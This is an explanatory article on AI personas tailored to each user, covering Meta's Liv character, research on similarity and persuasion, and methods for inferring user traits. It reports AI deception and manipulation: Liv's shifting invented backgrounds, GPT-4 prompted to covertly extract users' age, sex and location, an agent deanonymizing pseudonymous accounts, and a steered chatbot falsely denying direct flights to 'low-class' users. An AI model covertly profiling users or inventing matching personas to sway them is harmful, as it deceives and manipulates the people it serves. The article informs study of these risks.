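# AI personas tailored to each user's identity, and their use in persuasion and manipulation

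## What does it mean for an AI to tailor its persona to a user?

An AI system's persona is the identity it presents to a user, which can include a name, a face, a voice, a manner of speaking, a claimed background and membership of a group. Most chatbots have one, even if it is only a product name and a polite tone. Tailoring a persona means changing it to suit a particular user, usually so that the AI resembles them. The idea draws attention because people often respond well to others like themselves, and because software can present a different persona to each of a million users, which no salesperson or canvasser can do. Whether this resemblance makes the AI more persuasive is less settled than intuition suggests.

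### The case of Liv

In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched 28 AI characters with their own social media profiles. One of them, Liv, had an Instagram bio that began "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The characters attracted little interest until the end of 2024, when a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do. Users then found Liv and started posting screenshots of their chats.

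The columnist Karen Attiah chatted with Liv, Meta's Black AI character, on January 3, 2025, and described the exchange in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). Liv told her that it had a white mother of Irish and Polish descent and an African American father whose family came from Georgia. It gave other users different life stories. The journalist Parker Molloy posted a chat in which Liv said it had grown up in an Italian American home and picked up African American Vernacular English from its wife. Liv told some users it had Ethiopian and Italian roots. Attiah, who is Black, had not mentioned her race. When she asked how the chatbot chose a story for each user, it replied that its developers had supplied "demographic guessing tools" that worked from language patterns and choice of topic.

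This apparent confession is poor evidence of persona tailoring. Attiah did not treat the chatbot's account of itself as fact, and her question already contained the accusation, which made it easy for the chatbot to agree. Language models are also bad at describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them the same question about AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. The study tested whether models can predict their behaviour, not whether they can explain it, and it did not include Liv. Still, there is little reason to think a chatbot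 knows more about its developers' decisions than about its own habits.

An AI's persona could come to resemble its user without anyone having built a tool for that purpose. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor and illustrates the point with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks with it, but a language model typically doesn't pick one. It generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A character's ancestry can work the same way. Unless the developers specified it in the instructions, the model makes it up when somebody asks, and may make it up differently next time. The user's own words also influence each reply, so the invented ancestry could lean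 toward the user's.

The remaining explanations are chance, unplanned drift toward the user's cues, and deliberate design. Telling them apart would have taken many fresh conversations from accounts that differed only in what they revealed about their owners, but only a handful of screenshots survive. Meta removed Liv and the other 27 characters that same day. In the statement reported in Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), Meta blamed a bug that stopped people from blocking the accounts and did not mention the shifting life stories. The company did not respond to questions for NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*. Liv's claimed background varied between users, but nobody has shown that Meta designed the variation, let alone designed it to persuade. The executive's stated aim for such characters was to make Meta's apps more entertaining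 and engaging, which is a commercial goal but different from persuading users.

### Audience, message and source

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to promote a savings account. The bank can choose whom to contact, such as only parents of young children. It can change the argument, stressing school costs to one parent and job insecurity to another. Or it can keep the same argument and change who seems to be making it, so that a nurse hears from "Maria, who worked nights on a ward for ten years" and a farmer hears from a persona that claims to have grown up on a farm.

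Choosing the audience is called targeting, and using personal data to decide which message each person receives is usually called microtargeting. Message tailoring changes the arguments, examples or emphasis. Persona tailoring changes the source, meaning whoever appears to deliver the message, as when Maria becomes a farmer's daughter. Persuasion researchers have long treated the message and its source as separate things a persuader can change. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, note that a persuader can match an appeal's content, source or setting to its recipient, and that matching sometimes backfires.

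Much of the writing on AI and "personalization" concerns only the content of messages. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, for instance, defines personalized persuasion as tailoring a message's content to an individual's preferences, needs and motivations. Results about this kind of personalization are not direct evidence about faces, accents or invented biographies.

The distinction between source and message is not always clear. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot built to take on an invented life resembling the user's. In a sample reply to someone stressed at work, the chatbot says it was overwhelmed at its own job a few years earlier and found that short walks during breaks helped. The reply makes a claim about the source (it has had the same experience) and gives advice (take walks),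 so if the user then takes more walks, either could be responsible.

### The layers of a persona

A persona has several layers, and a system can adapt one while leaving the rest alone.

- Face: a profile picture, an avatar or a video likeness. PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025) describes the feed of "Grandpa Brian", another Meta character, which showed him in a series of lifestyle images. A tailored version might show each user a face of roughly their own age.
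- Voice: the pitch, pace and apparent age or sex of synthetic speech. An assistant could sound young to a teenager and elderly to a pensioner. At the far end lies the voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, possibly the listener.
- Accent: a telephone agent might sound Glaswegian to callers from Glasgow. Accent is part of the voice but carries its own information, since listeners hear region and class in it.
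- Style: vocabulary, formality, length, punctuation. Liv opened its chat with Attiah by inviting her to "spill the tea". Copying the user's own way of writing or speaking, or the personality it expresses, is style matching.
- Claimed experience: things the AI supposedly did or lived through. Sherwood News' *Meta's fake AI users are here and they're giving everybody the creeps* (2025) quotes a post in which Liv celebrated a winter dance that its parent-teacher association had spent months planning. Grandpa Brian's replies, according to Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, included a birth in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrants.
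- Group membership: race, religion, nationality, party, profession, parenthood. Liv's bio claimed to be Black, queer and a mother in its first few words.

With Liv, the public profile was the same for every visitor. What changed from chat to chat was the family background underneath it.

It also matters who chooses the persona and whether the user knows. A user who picks a voice from a settings menu can change it back. The provider chose Liv's profile, which was the same for everyone. A system might instead infer from a user's spelling that she is Australian and start presenting itself as Australian too, without telling her. Only this last user lacks information that might affect how she takes the advice. Whether users have such information matters a great deal in deciding if an adaptation counts as manipulation, meaning influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement.

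Real systems mix these arrangements. Oh and colleagues' chatbot wrote five personas based on the worries each user had described, then let the user pick one, so the user chose from options that the system had already tailored. A user who sees an "AI" label may still not know that a persona is tailored. CNN's *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (2025) reported that Liv's profile carried the words "AI managed by Meta" and that its photos had small watermarks. A careful reader of that profile would know that Liv was software, but not that Liv might describe a different mother to the next person who asked.

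### What studies measure

Researchers who test such systems look at four kinds of outcome, and headlines often run them together.

Rapport is a user's sense of connection, attention and ease with a conversation partner. Studies mostly measure it with questionnaires. Oh and colleagues recruited 210 people to talk about their career worries with a chatbot and analysed data from 170 of them. Each person talked with a plain chatbot, one that made generic remarks about its own feelings, or the one with an invented life like theirs. The last scored highest on every rapport item, with the clearest gains over the plain chatbot on items such as personal relevance and a felt bond. Some of that advantage may have come from letting people choose the chatbot's persona. The study did not test whether the chatbots influenced people's opinions or decisions.

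Trust is the belief that the AI is competent, reliable or honest. An opinion is what a person thinks about the matter under discussion. A decision is what the person then does or chooses, such as which product they buy, whether they donate or how they vote. Many experiments instead measure a stated intention or a hypothetical choice, which is easier to collect but weaker evidence of what people actually do.

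These outcomes don't always occur together. Someone may enjoy a conversation but find the argument weak, or agree with an argument but not act on it because acting takes money or effort. And an AI that already shares a person's opinion has no different view to persuade them of. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants judged models that shared their opinions to be more trustworthy and more competent. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) point out in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a paper on investment advice, that these models also changed opinions the least. A company that judged persuasiveness by trust ratings alone would therefore have chosen the wrong model.

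Rahman and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment, where decisions changed but trust did not. The experiment also serves to explain the statistics that appear throughout the literature.

### Reading the numbers

The study was a randomised experiment, so chance decided which version of the AI each participant got. With enough participants, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, such as age, experience or stubbornness, and any later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the AI. The people who chatted with Liv chose to do so themselves, which is one reason their screenshots are weak evidence.

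Rahman and colleagues had 240 American investors rank three drug companies' stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its message by tying its arguments to their job, income, household and values. Independently of this, for half of all participants it tailored its persona by matching its writing style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts.

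Of the 120 people who received tailored arguments from the AI, 71 (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 (35.0%) of the 120 others, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Calling this a 69% increase would also be correct, since 59.2 is 1.69 times 35.0, but would sound much more dramatic. Among participants who got neither kind of tailoring, 26.7% still changed their ranking after talking to the AI. Without this comparison group, researchers would have credited tailoring with changes that any conversation with this AI could have produced.

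An odds ratio is another way to express this gap. The odds of changing a ranking are the number of people who changed it divided by the number who did not. They were 71 to 49 in the tailored group, or about 1.45, and 42 to 78 in the other, or about 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.69, where 1 would mean no difference. Rahman and colleagues report 2.76 because their model also accounts for the style matching. The odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities, but people in the tailored group were 1.7 times as likely to change their ranking, not 2.8 times.

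A sample can only estimate the true effect, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If they repeated the study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.62 to 4.68, which is wide enough to leave the size of the effect uncertain but lies entirely above 1, the value that means no effect. For style matching the odds ratio was 1.72, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.93, so its lower end is very close to 1. The team had tested several outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. After a standard correction for this, the style result was no longer statistically significant. With 240 people, the study was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none, so style matching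 may still have one.

A changed ranking also doesn't always mean a person was persuaded, since they can move away from the AI's view. Message tailoring had an odds ratio of 2.04 (interval 1.23 to 3.38) for movement toward the ranking the AI argued for, which was measured separately. Tailoring did not detectably change ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, likeability or intelligence, but participants correctly reported feeling more influenced (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Participants had no money at stake.

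## Are people more easily persuaded by someone like themselves?

People are sometimes more easily persuaded by someone like themselves, but less reliably than sales folklore suggests. Psychologists have tested the idea with human persuaders since the 1960s. They have good evidence that people like others who resemble them, but much patchier evidence that resemblance changes people's minds or behaviour. In some settings it makes the listener warier.

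### Similarity and liking

Donn Byrne, an American psychologist, began the modern work on this subject with the "bogus stranger" procedure. Students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes. Later they read one supposedly completed by another student and rated how much they liked that person. Byrne had made up the answers to match the participant's own on a chosen share of the questions. The larger the share, the more participants liked the stranger. Byrne attributed this to reinforcement. He argued that agreement is pleasant because it reassures people that they see the world correctly, and that they come to like whoever provides it.

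In *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, Montoya and Horton (2013) pooled 240 laboratory studies and found that shared attitudes had a larger effect on attraction when they were central to participants' identities than when they were peripheral.

An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008), combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field investigations. It compared actual similarity, which researchers measure or set themselves, with perceived similarity, which is how alike people think they are. The average correlation with attraction was 0.47 for actual similarity and 0.39 for perceived similarity, both large effects by the standards of social psychology. Squaring these correlations shows that actual similarity accounted for about 22% of the variation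 in attraction and perceived similarity for about 15%.

Within these averages, actual similarity predicted attraction best when participants never met the other person, as in Byrne's procedure. The effect was significantly smaller once people had interacted, and in existing relationships it was no longer statistically significant. Perceived similarity predicted attraction at every stage, but that result is harder to interpret because attraction can also increase perceived similarity. People tend to overestimate how much they have in common with partners they already like.

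These studies measured attraction, so they are not yet evidence about persuasion. The strangers in Byrne's studies also shared participants' attitudes, whereas a tailored persona might share only a user's age or home town. And a persuader who wanted to exploit Byrne's effect would have to agree with people about something other than the issue being argued. Otherwise, the persuader would end up like the opinion-sharing chatbots in the previous section, which were trusted but not very persuasive.

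### Birthdays and tins of paint

Even a meaningless coincidence can make people more willing to do what someone asks. *What a Coincidence!* (Burger, Messian and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies in which someone made a request of undergraduates. Students who believed they shared a birthday, a first name or a fingerprint similarity with the requester complied more often than students who knew of no such link.

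Two further comparisons help explain this effect. Students who heard that they had something in common with someone other than the requester were no more compliant than usual, so the coincidence had not simply put them in a good mood. A shared feature also made no difference when students believed it was widespread. Burger and colleagues concluded that sharing a rare trait makes people feel briefly connected to the requester, and that this feeling guides their answer when they aren't thinking very hard.

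Timothy Brock's 1965 field experiment, *Communicator-Recipient Similarity and Decision Change*, tested persuasion in the paint department of a shop. After a customer chose a paint, the salesman recommended a cheaper or more expensive one and said he had used it himself. He told some customers that his job had been about the size of theirs, and others that it had taken 20 times as much paint. Customers followed his advice more often when his job resembled their own, even though the larger job would have given him more experience with the paint.

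The shared trait in Brock's shop was directly relevant to the decision. *Similarity, Credibility, and Attitude Change* (1970), a research review by Simons, Berkowitz and Moyer, concluded that similarity helps mainly when it is relevant to the topic. Burger's results may not be an exception, even though a shared birthday is irrelevant to the request, because the review was about attitude change and people can grant a request without changing their attitudes.

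### Black doctors and Black patients in Oakland

*Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) describes an experiment at a free Saturday clinic that the researchers opened in Oakland, California, in the autumn and winter of 2017–18. They recruited more than 1,300 Black men, mostly in barbershops, and offered them a health screening. About half came, and the main analysis covers 637 of them. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of whom were Black. Accepting the doctor's advice could involve a needle.

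The experiment separated the effect of seeing a doctor's photograph from the effect of meeting the doctor. Alone in a patient room, each man first saw his doctor's surname and a large photograph of the doctor on a tablet. He then chose any of four tests, for blood pressure, body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height), diabetes and cholesterol, and decided whether to have a flu shot. After that the doctor came in, with instructions to encourage every service, and the man could change his choices.

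Men who saw a photograph of a Black doctor on the tablet chose as many services as men who saw a doctor of another race. After the meeting, however, those with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up preventive services. The gap was widest for tests that required blood. Cholesterol screening rose by 26 points, or 71%, which implies an increase from roughly 37% of men to 63%. J-PAL, a research centre that helped to fund the trial, reports in its summary, *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services*, that the difference for body mass index, which needs only scales and a measuring tape, was 16 points on a base of 60%. For comparison, when Alsan and colleagues offered some men money for the flu shot, $5 increased demand at the tablet stage by 19 points and $10 by 30.

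On feedback forms, however, the men rated Black and non-Black doctors equally highly. Satisfaction ratings alone would have missed the effect, which was clear from what the men agreed to have done.

With only 14 doctors, it is hard to rule out that the Black doctors were simply better at the job, but several checks provide evidence against it. The result held when the team excluded the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. The two groups were similar in age, experience and medical school rank, and the non-Black doctors were more likely to report that they could talk reluctant patients into a test. The clinic also treated 12 people of other backgrounds, who were 20 percentage points less likely to choose the invasive services when they had a Black doctor. That is a very small sample, but if the Black doctors were better in general, they should have done better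 with these patients too.

Alsan and colleagues think the most likely explanation is better communication. Men talked to Black doctors about their health more often, especially the men who went on to have an invasive test. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men, respondents chose a doctor of their own race as the most qualified only about half the time. When asked who would understand their concerns, nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men chose a doctor of their own race.

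The trial is strong evidence that the right human messenger can change what people do about their health, but weaker evidence that an invented persona can. Each man met a real person, with their own manner of speaking and life history, and the trial didn't isolate which of these traits mattered. A photograph is the easiest part to copy, but it had no effect on its own.

### Messengers in health campaigns

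Everyone giving advice in Oakland was a licensed physician, so patients never had to choose between resemblance and expertise. Public health programmes often do, for instance when deciding whether to send a nurse or someone from the neighbourhood. *Conceptualizing the Influence of Social Agents of Behavior Change* (Durantini, Albarracín and colleagues, 2006), a meta-analysis of 166 HIV-prevention interventions, found that experts generally produced more behaviour change than lay members of the community. Similarity also helped, whether the messenger resembled the recipients demographically or in behaviour. Together, these findings favour an expert who resembles the audience, and they count against the assumption that a peer will outperform a professional just by being a peer. Programmes that employ experts may also differ in other ways, such as funding, so the meta-analysis isolates the messenger's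 effect less well than a single randomised trial would.

Campaigns also use messengers the audience never meets, such as a patient who tells their story in a leaflet. Ooms, Hoeks and Jansen (2019), in *Hey, that could be me*, gave 324 Dutch students and 258 adults over 40 a story of about 500 words. The narrator was a man with testicular cancer or a woman with breast cancer, aged either 22 or 50. Each story ended by urging readers to examine themselves every month. Each participant read one of the four versions, chosen at random, so the narrator could match them in age, gender, both or neither.

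Most of the comparisons showed little effect. Matching the narrator's gender to the reader's did not change readers' attitudes toward donating to a cancer charity or their intention to donate. Matching age did not change attitudes either. It increased students' intention to donate from 2.66 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale, but made no significant difference for older adults. This difference between the age groups explained about 1.3% of the variation in donation intentions, which is a small effect, and people who intend to donate may not do so. Sharing both age and gender with the narrator worked no better than sharing one of them.

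### Why a similar source might persuade

Researchers have proposed several reasons why similarity might persuade, and they lead to different expectations about which shared traits should work, and on whom.

The simplest explanation is that people like those who resemble them and agree with those they like. If so, almost any shared trait should help persuade, even a birthday, and it should have the most influence on people who care little about the issue. Chaiken (1980) tested whether caring matters by varying how likable a communicator was and how many arguments they gave. Among participants with little stake in the issue, a likable communicator changed more opinions, and the number of arguments made no difference. In a second experiment, low-stake participants changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable person than after five from an unlikable one, while participants with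 a real stake leaned slightly the other way. Liking is therefore a plausible explanation for Burger's birthday results, but it explains the Oakland results poorly because the men there liked both groups of doctors and had good reason to pay attention.

People may also find similar sources persuasive because they infer shared interests. A person with the same job, budget or illness probably wants the same things from a product, so what suited them is useful evidence. If this is right, only relevant similarities should count, as Simons and colleagues concluded. Brock's customers would also have been behaving sensibly, because somebody who has painted one living room may be a better guide to painting a living room than somebody who has painted a warehouse. Similarity should also persuade less when the source has something to gain that the customer does not, such as a salesman's commission.

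A similar messenger can also make a subject seem relevant. In the study of cancer stories, young women were more willing to examine themselves when the narrator was their age (4.96 against 4.07 on the seven-point scale), and so were older men (4.74 against 3.91). Breast cancer mostly affects older women and testicular cancer younger men, so these readers could most easily have assumed that they were not at risk. Ooms and colleagues suggest that a narrator of their own age made them realise that they were. Young men and older women, the groups usually affected, showed no significant difference. The team had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, the narrator persuaded readers by changing what they believed about themselves, which could happen even if they didn't particularly like the narrator.

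Group loyalty is another possible explanation, since people who identify strongly with a group may take a member's side simply because they belong to it. If so, there should be an effect only for groups people care about, and it should appear as soon as they learn who the source is. The Oakland experiment gives this explanation mixed support. Sharing a doctor's race mattered, while sharing a doctor's approximate age or level of education did not, although Alsan and colleagues had not randomised age or education. But attachment to the group, or aversion to outsiders, should have affected the men's choices when they saw the doctor's photograph, and it did not.

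People often resist when they feel someone is ordering them about, a response psychologists call reactance. Advice from a peer may feel less like an order, so similarity should help most when a message is blunt. But similarity can also increase resistance. *The Curse of Similarity* (Qi, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studied shoppers who received a recommendation from a salesperson. Those who knew little about the product followed a salesperson of their own ethnicity or gender more readily, but those who knew it well were more easily persuaded by someone different.

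Qi and colleagues argue that people find it easier to imagine what someone like themselves is thinking, and so feel surer of their conclusions about that person. Shoppers who need help look for signs of helpfulness and become more confident that they have found them, while shoppers who already know what they want watch for a sales pitch and become more confident that they are hearing one. Consistent with this explanation, the difference between the two groups weakened when participants received the product free and the salesperson had less to gain. The difference appeared again in an experiment with 421 people who could make real purchases, and in 10,554 telephone sales records from an insurance company. New insurance customers bought more readily from a salesperson of their own sex, while existing customers were more likely to renew with one of the opposite sex. These records support the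 theory but don't prove it, because the company had not run an experiment and new and existing customers differ in more than their knowledge of insurance.

### Where similarity stops working

Relying on resemblance is therefore risky with anyone who suspects a motive, and presumably riskier if the resemblance looks like an act. The salespeople in Qi's experiments were not faking their ethnicity to please the customer, but a politician who suddenly acquires a local accent gives listeners direct evidence of wanting something from them.

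Someone similar can also fail to persuade simply because they lack expertise. A neighbour with a wall like yours can give you a useful opinion of a paint, but their opinion of a drug interaction is worth much less, however alike you are. This difference would explain why Brock's customers preferred the less experienced man, while Durantini and colleagues found that experts did better in HIV programmes.

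Matching can also go wrong when the persuader matches a stereotype instead of a person. Baxter, Czarnecka and colleagues (2022), in *Masculine men do not like feminine wording*, tested British leaflets that encouraged people to walk for half an hour a day. A male or female doctor endorsed each leaflet, and the text used either stereotypically masculine words such as "determination" or stereotypically feminine ones such as "gentle". In the first study, which collected 247 questionnaires in a shopping centre, women liked the leaflet best when a female doctor used feminine wording, and men when a male doctor used masculine wording, as the stereotype predicts. But both sexes reported the strongest intention to act after feminine wording from a male doctor, which matched women only in the wording and men only in the doctor's sex.

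In a later study, Baxter and colleagues asked participants how strongly they identified with masculine and feminine roles. Only men with a strongly masculine identity reacted badly to feminine wording. Everyone else responded much the same to either version. A system that tailored the leaflet by sex alone would have changed it for many people for whom the change made little difference. The leaflets varied both the wording and the endorser, so the study tested message tailoring and source similarity together.

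Finally, giving a character the participant's age or nationality does not guarantee that the participant will feel similar to the character. In the cancer stories, students rated a narrator of their own age as more like them than an older one (4.16 against 3.05 out of seven). The older adults saw no difference (2.98 against 3.02), but they identified more with the 22-year-old. Ooms and colleagues suggest this may be because many people over 40 think of themselves as younger than they are, and because some may have been thinking of their own children.

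Studies of similarity often find weak or no effects on persuasion. Ooms and colleagues cite a systematic review by De Graaf and colleagues in which making a story's protagonist similar to the reader hardly ever affected persuasion. They also describe two nearly identical experiments by Chen and colleagues that matched the protagonist's age and gender to those of student readers. Matching made a story about caffeine overdose more persuasive, but not one about type 2 diabetes.

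Readers who felt similar to the narrator did become more absorbed in the cancer stories, and more absorbed readers had more favourable attitudes and intentions. This suggests that a persuader should focus more on perceived similarity than on matching demographics. But Ooms and colleagues measured perceived similarity after people had read the story, so being moved by it may well have made readers feel more similar to the narrator.

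## How can an AI work out who a user is and present itself as similar?

To resemble a user, an AI system needs some idea of who the user is and a name, voice or life story to match. Current language models can easily invent these details. Inferring the user's identity is harder than it appears from the best-known results, because accuracy depends on how much the person has written and whether the text contains clues.

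### Signals

The simplest source of information about users is what they tell the AI themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An automated classifier found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. People mostly mentioned their work or education, habits and state of mind, often while asking for help with something else, and rarely stated their age or gender.

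A chatbot with a memory can carry such details from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT does this through its memory feature and custom instructions, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes. Connected accounts can add more. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google and YouTube histories. A language model guessed religion and income better from searches than from chats, and age, education and voting preference better from chats. The advertisements a person sees also contain clues, because advertisers choose who sees them. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model guessed the right age bracket for 41% of users from their ads, about twice the success rate of always naming the most common bracket.

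Word choice can reveal personal details people didn't mean to share. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. Voices convey pitch, accent and apparent age. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that models can also infer personal attributes from images.

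If these signals fall short, a chatbot can steer the conversation to draw out the missing details. Staab and colleagues simulated this by instructing GPT-4 to act as a friendly companion while secretly trying to find out users' age, sex and where they lived. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed right 59.2% of the time. The team simulated the users because testing real people would have raised serious ethical concerns, but real users might be more or less guarded.

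A system could also find out a user's real identity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified the people behind pseudonymous Hacker News accounts with high precision. Once a system has a name, it can look up what that person has published elsewhere.

### Inference

Staab and colleagues also ran an early test of how well language models guess personal attributes from ordinary writing. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked about eight attributes. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

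These figures are easy to overinterpret because the researchers did not know the users' real details. They labeled the users by reading the comments themselves, and scored the models only on labels they were fairly sure of, which left about two of the eight attributes per user. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was nearly as good as a careful human reader at finding clues when they existed, but it provides little evidence about users who left none.

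*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) checked its guesses against better data, the age or sex that 208 Reddit users had displayed in tags on their accounts. The team removed comments that stated the answer outright. Their profiler, which runs on GPT-4o, got sex right for 88.5% of users and age for 80.8%, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. It also listed the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of what a person had written. Those few posts were often enough, since a model given only them still got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts.

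The study of ChatGPT histories more closely resembles a chatbot profiling its own users. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people identified themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users. They report F1 scores, which combine how often a model's guesses about a group are right with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the largest group. A conventional classifier did almost as well as the language model on age, scoring 0.48.

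The model identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It recognised 95% of Indian users but 53% of Pakistani users, many of whom it placed in the United States or Britain. These errors came from assumptions visible in its written explanations, where it treated technical topics as signs of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth.

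When the model got a person's gender or country right, it had usually settled on the answer within the first 5% of their history, or about 50 messages, since these volunteers had sent around a thousand each on average. A first conversation offers much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to describe the user in each of 7,481 real conversations, working from one conversation at a time. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. The team had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money, so a better result may be possible, but some conversations probably contain no clue to attributes such as the user's religion.

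An AI can also guess a user's politics by combining weak clues. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats in the United States using their posts about other subjects. GPT-4o scored about 0.6 from a single Reddit text, where chance would be 0.5, and 0.80 after combining its most confident guesses about each user. On the website Debate.org, the combined score was 0.69. Posts about religion revealed more about a user's party than posts about sport or music. The Reddit figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments were popular in partisan forums, and people with weaker loyalties should be harder to classify.

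Speech reveals less about a user to an AI than one might expect. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems with recordings in which the voice and the words suggested different things about the speaker, such as someone with an Australian accent reading a passage about Italy. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 attempts per speaker, and usually named the country in the passage. When older voices read lines written for a small child, it always guessed a child's age. The best system on accents, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, recognised the Indian speaker's accent in 13 of 15 attempts but never recognised the Mandarin speaker's.

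This test was unusually hard because the words and voice conflicted, but *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) also found that speech models were poor at identifying accents. Three other models identified 19.4% of accents, compared with 16.7% for random guessing, and 95% of their answers were mainstream US English. Some models were better at identifying gender. The best was right 98.3% of the time, though the worst did no better than chance. These are general-purpose conversation systems, and a company could add software built to recognise accents.

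### Representation

A chatbot might adapt to users by reacting to particular words, without forming any overall estimate of who they are. Researchers look for such an estimate with probes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, known as its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as the user's age. If the predictions are accurate, the model's activity contains that information in some form.

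Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, an older open model, to identify a user's age, gender, education and social class. They used thousands of artificial conversations in which language models played users with a given trait. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they had not seen.

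The team then displayed the probes' predictions beside the chat window and let 19 people use the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the predictions about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate. Five were uncomfortable seeing it, though participants also said they preferred a visible model they could correct to a hidden one.

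They could correct it because a probe also gives researchers a direction for pushing the model's internal activity. Pushing it one way makes the chatbot respond as if the user were, say, older or richer. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly judged which answer belonged to which kind of user at least 93% of the time. Some of the changes were troubling. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed that no direct flights existed. One participant made the same change while planning ten days in the Maldives and got an eight-day itinerary.

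Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a simple classifier given only the words of the artificial conversations, and not the model's internal activity, was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The language models that wrote those conversations had been instructed to make the user's identity show, so the text alone revealed it. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

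This objection is weaker against the editing experiment, which changed what the chatbot did. The experiment shows that Llama-2-Chat can respond to something like an internal setting for class or gender, but not whether the model sets it correctly for real people. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, controlled the text more tightly by building 14,000 conversations from templates. They trained their probes on short introductions, then had the simulated user mention foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a particular group. All three models they tested shifted their inferences about the user toward that group, especially for gender and race. This sometimes happened even when the user had begun by stating a different identity, as when a man asked about clothing design. Pushing the models' internal activity toward the stated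 identity corrected the mistake.

Probes did much worse on real conversations. In the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the best probe scored around 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50. Chatbots most likely infer a rough picture of their users, based heavily on stereotypes, that affects their replies.

### Generation

Once a system has a profile of the user, it can condition a language model on that profile, usually by adding a description of the desired persona to the model's prompt. This doesn't change the model itself.

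Oh and colleagues' chatbot, which invented a life resembling the user's, works in three stages, all run on GPT-4o. In the first, the chatbot asks what is worrying the user and gathers some context. After every two turns, the system checks whether it has enough information, and the chatbot keeps asking if it doesn't.

In the second stage, the system sorts the user's traits into known and unknown, leaving the unknown ones blank instead of guessing. It then writes five personas, each with a background and a story about overcoming a problem like the user's. All five share the user's main concern but differ in details such as age or profession. A computer science student worried about finding work might see a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to break into AI research.

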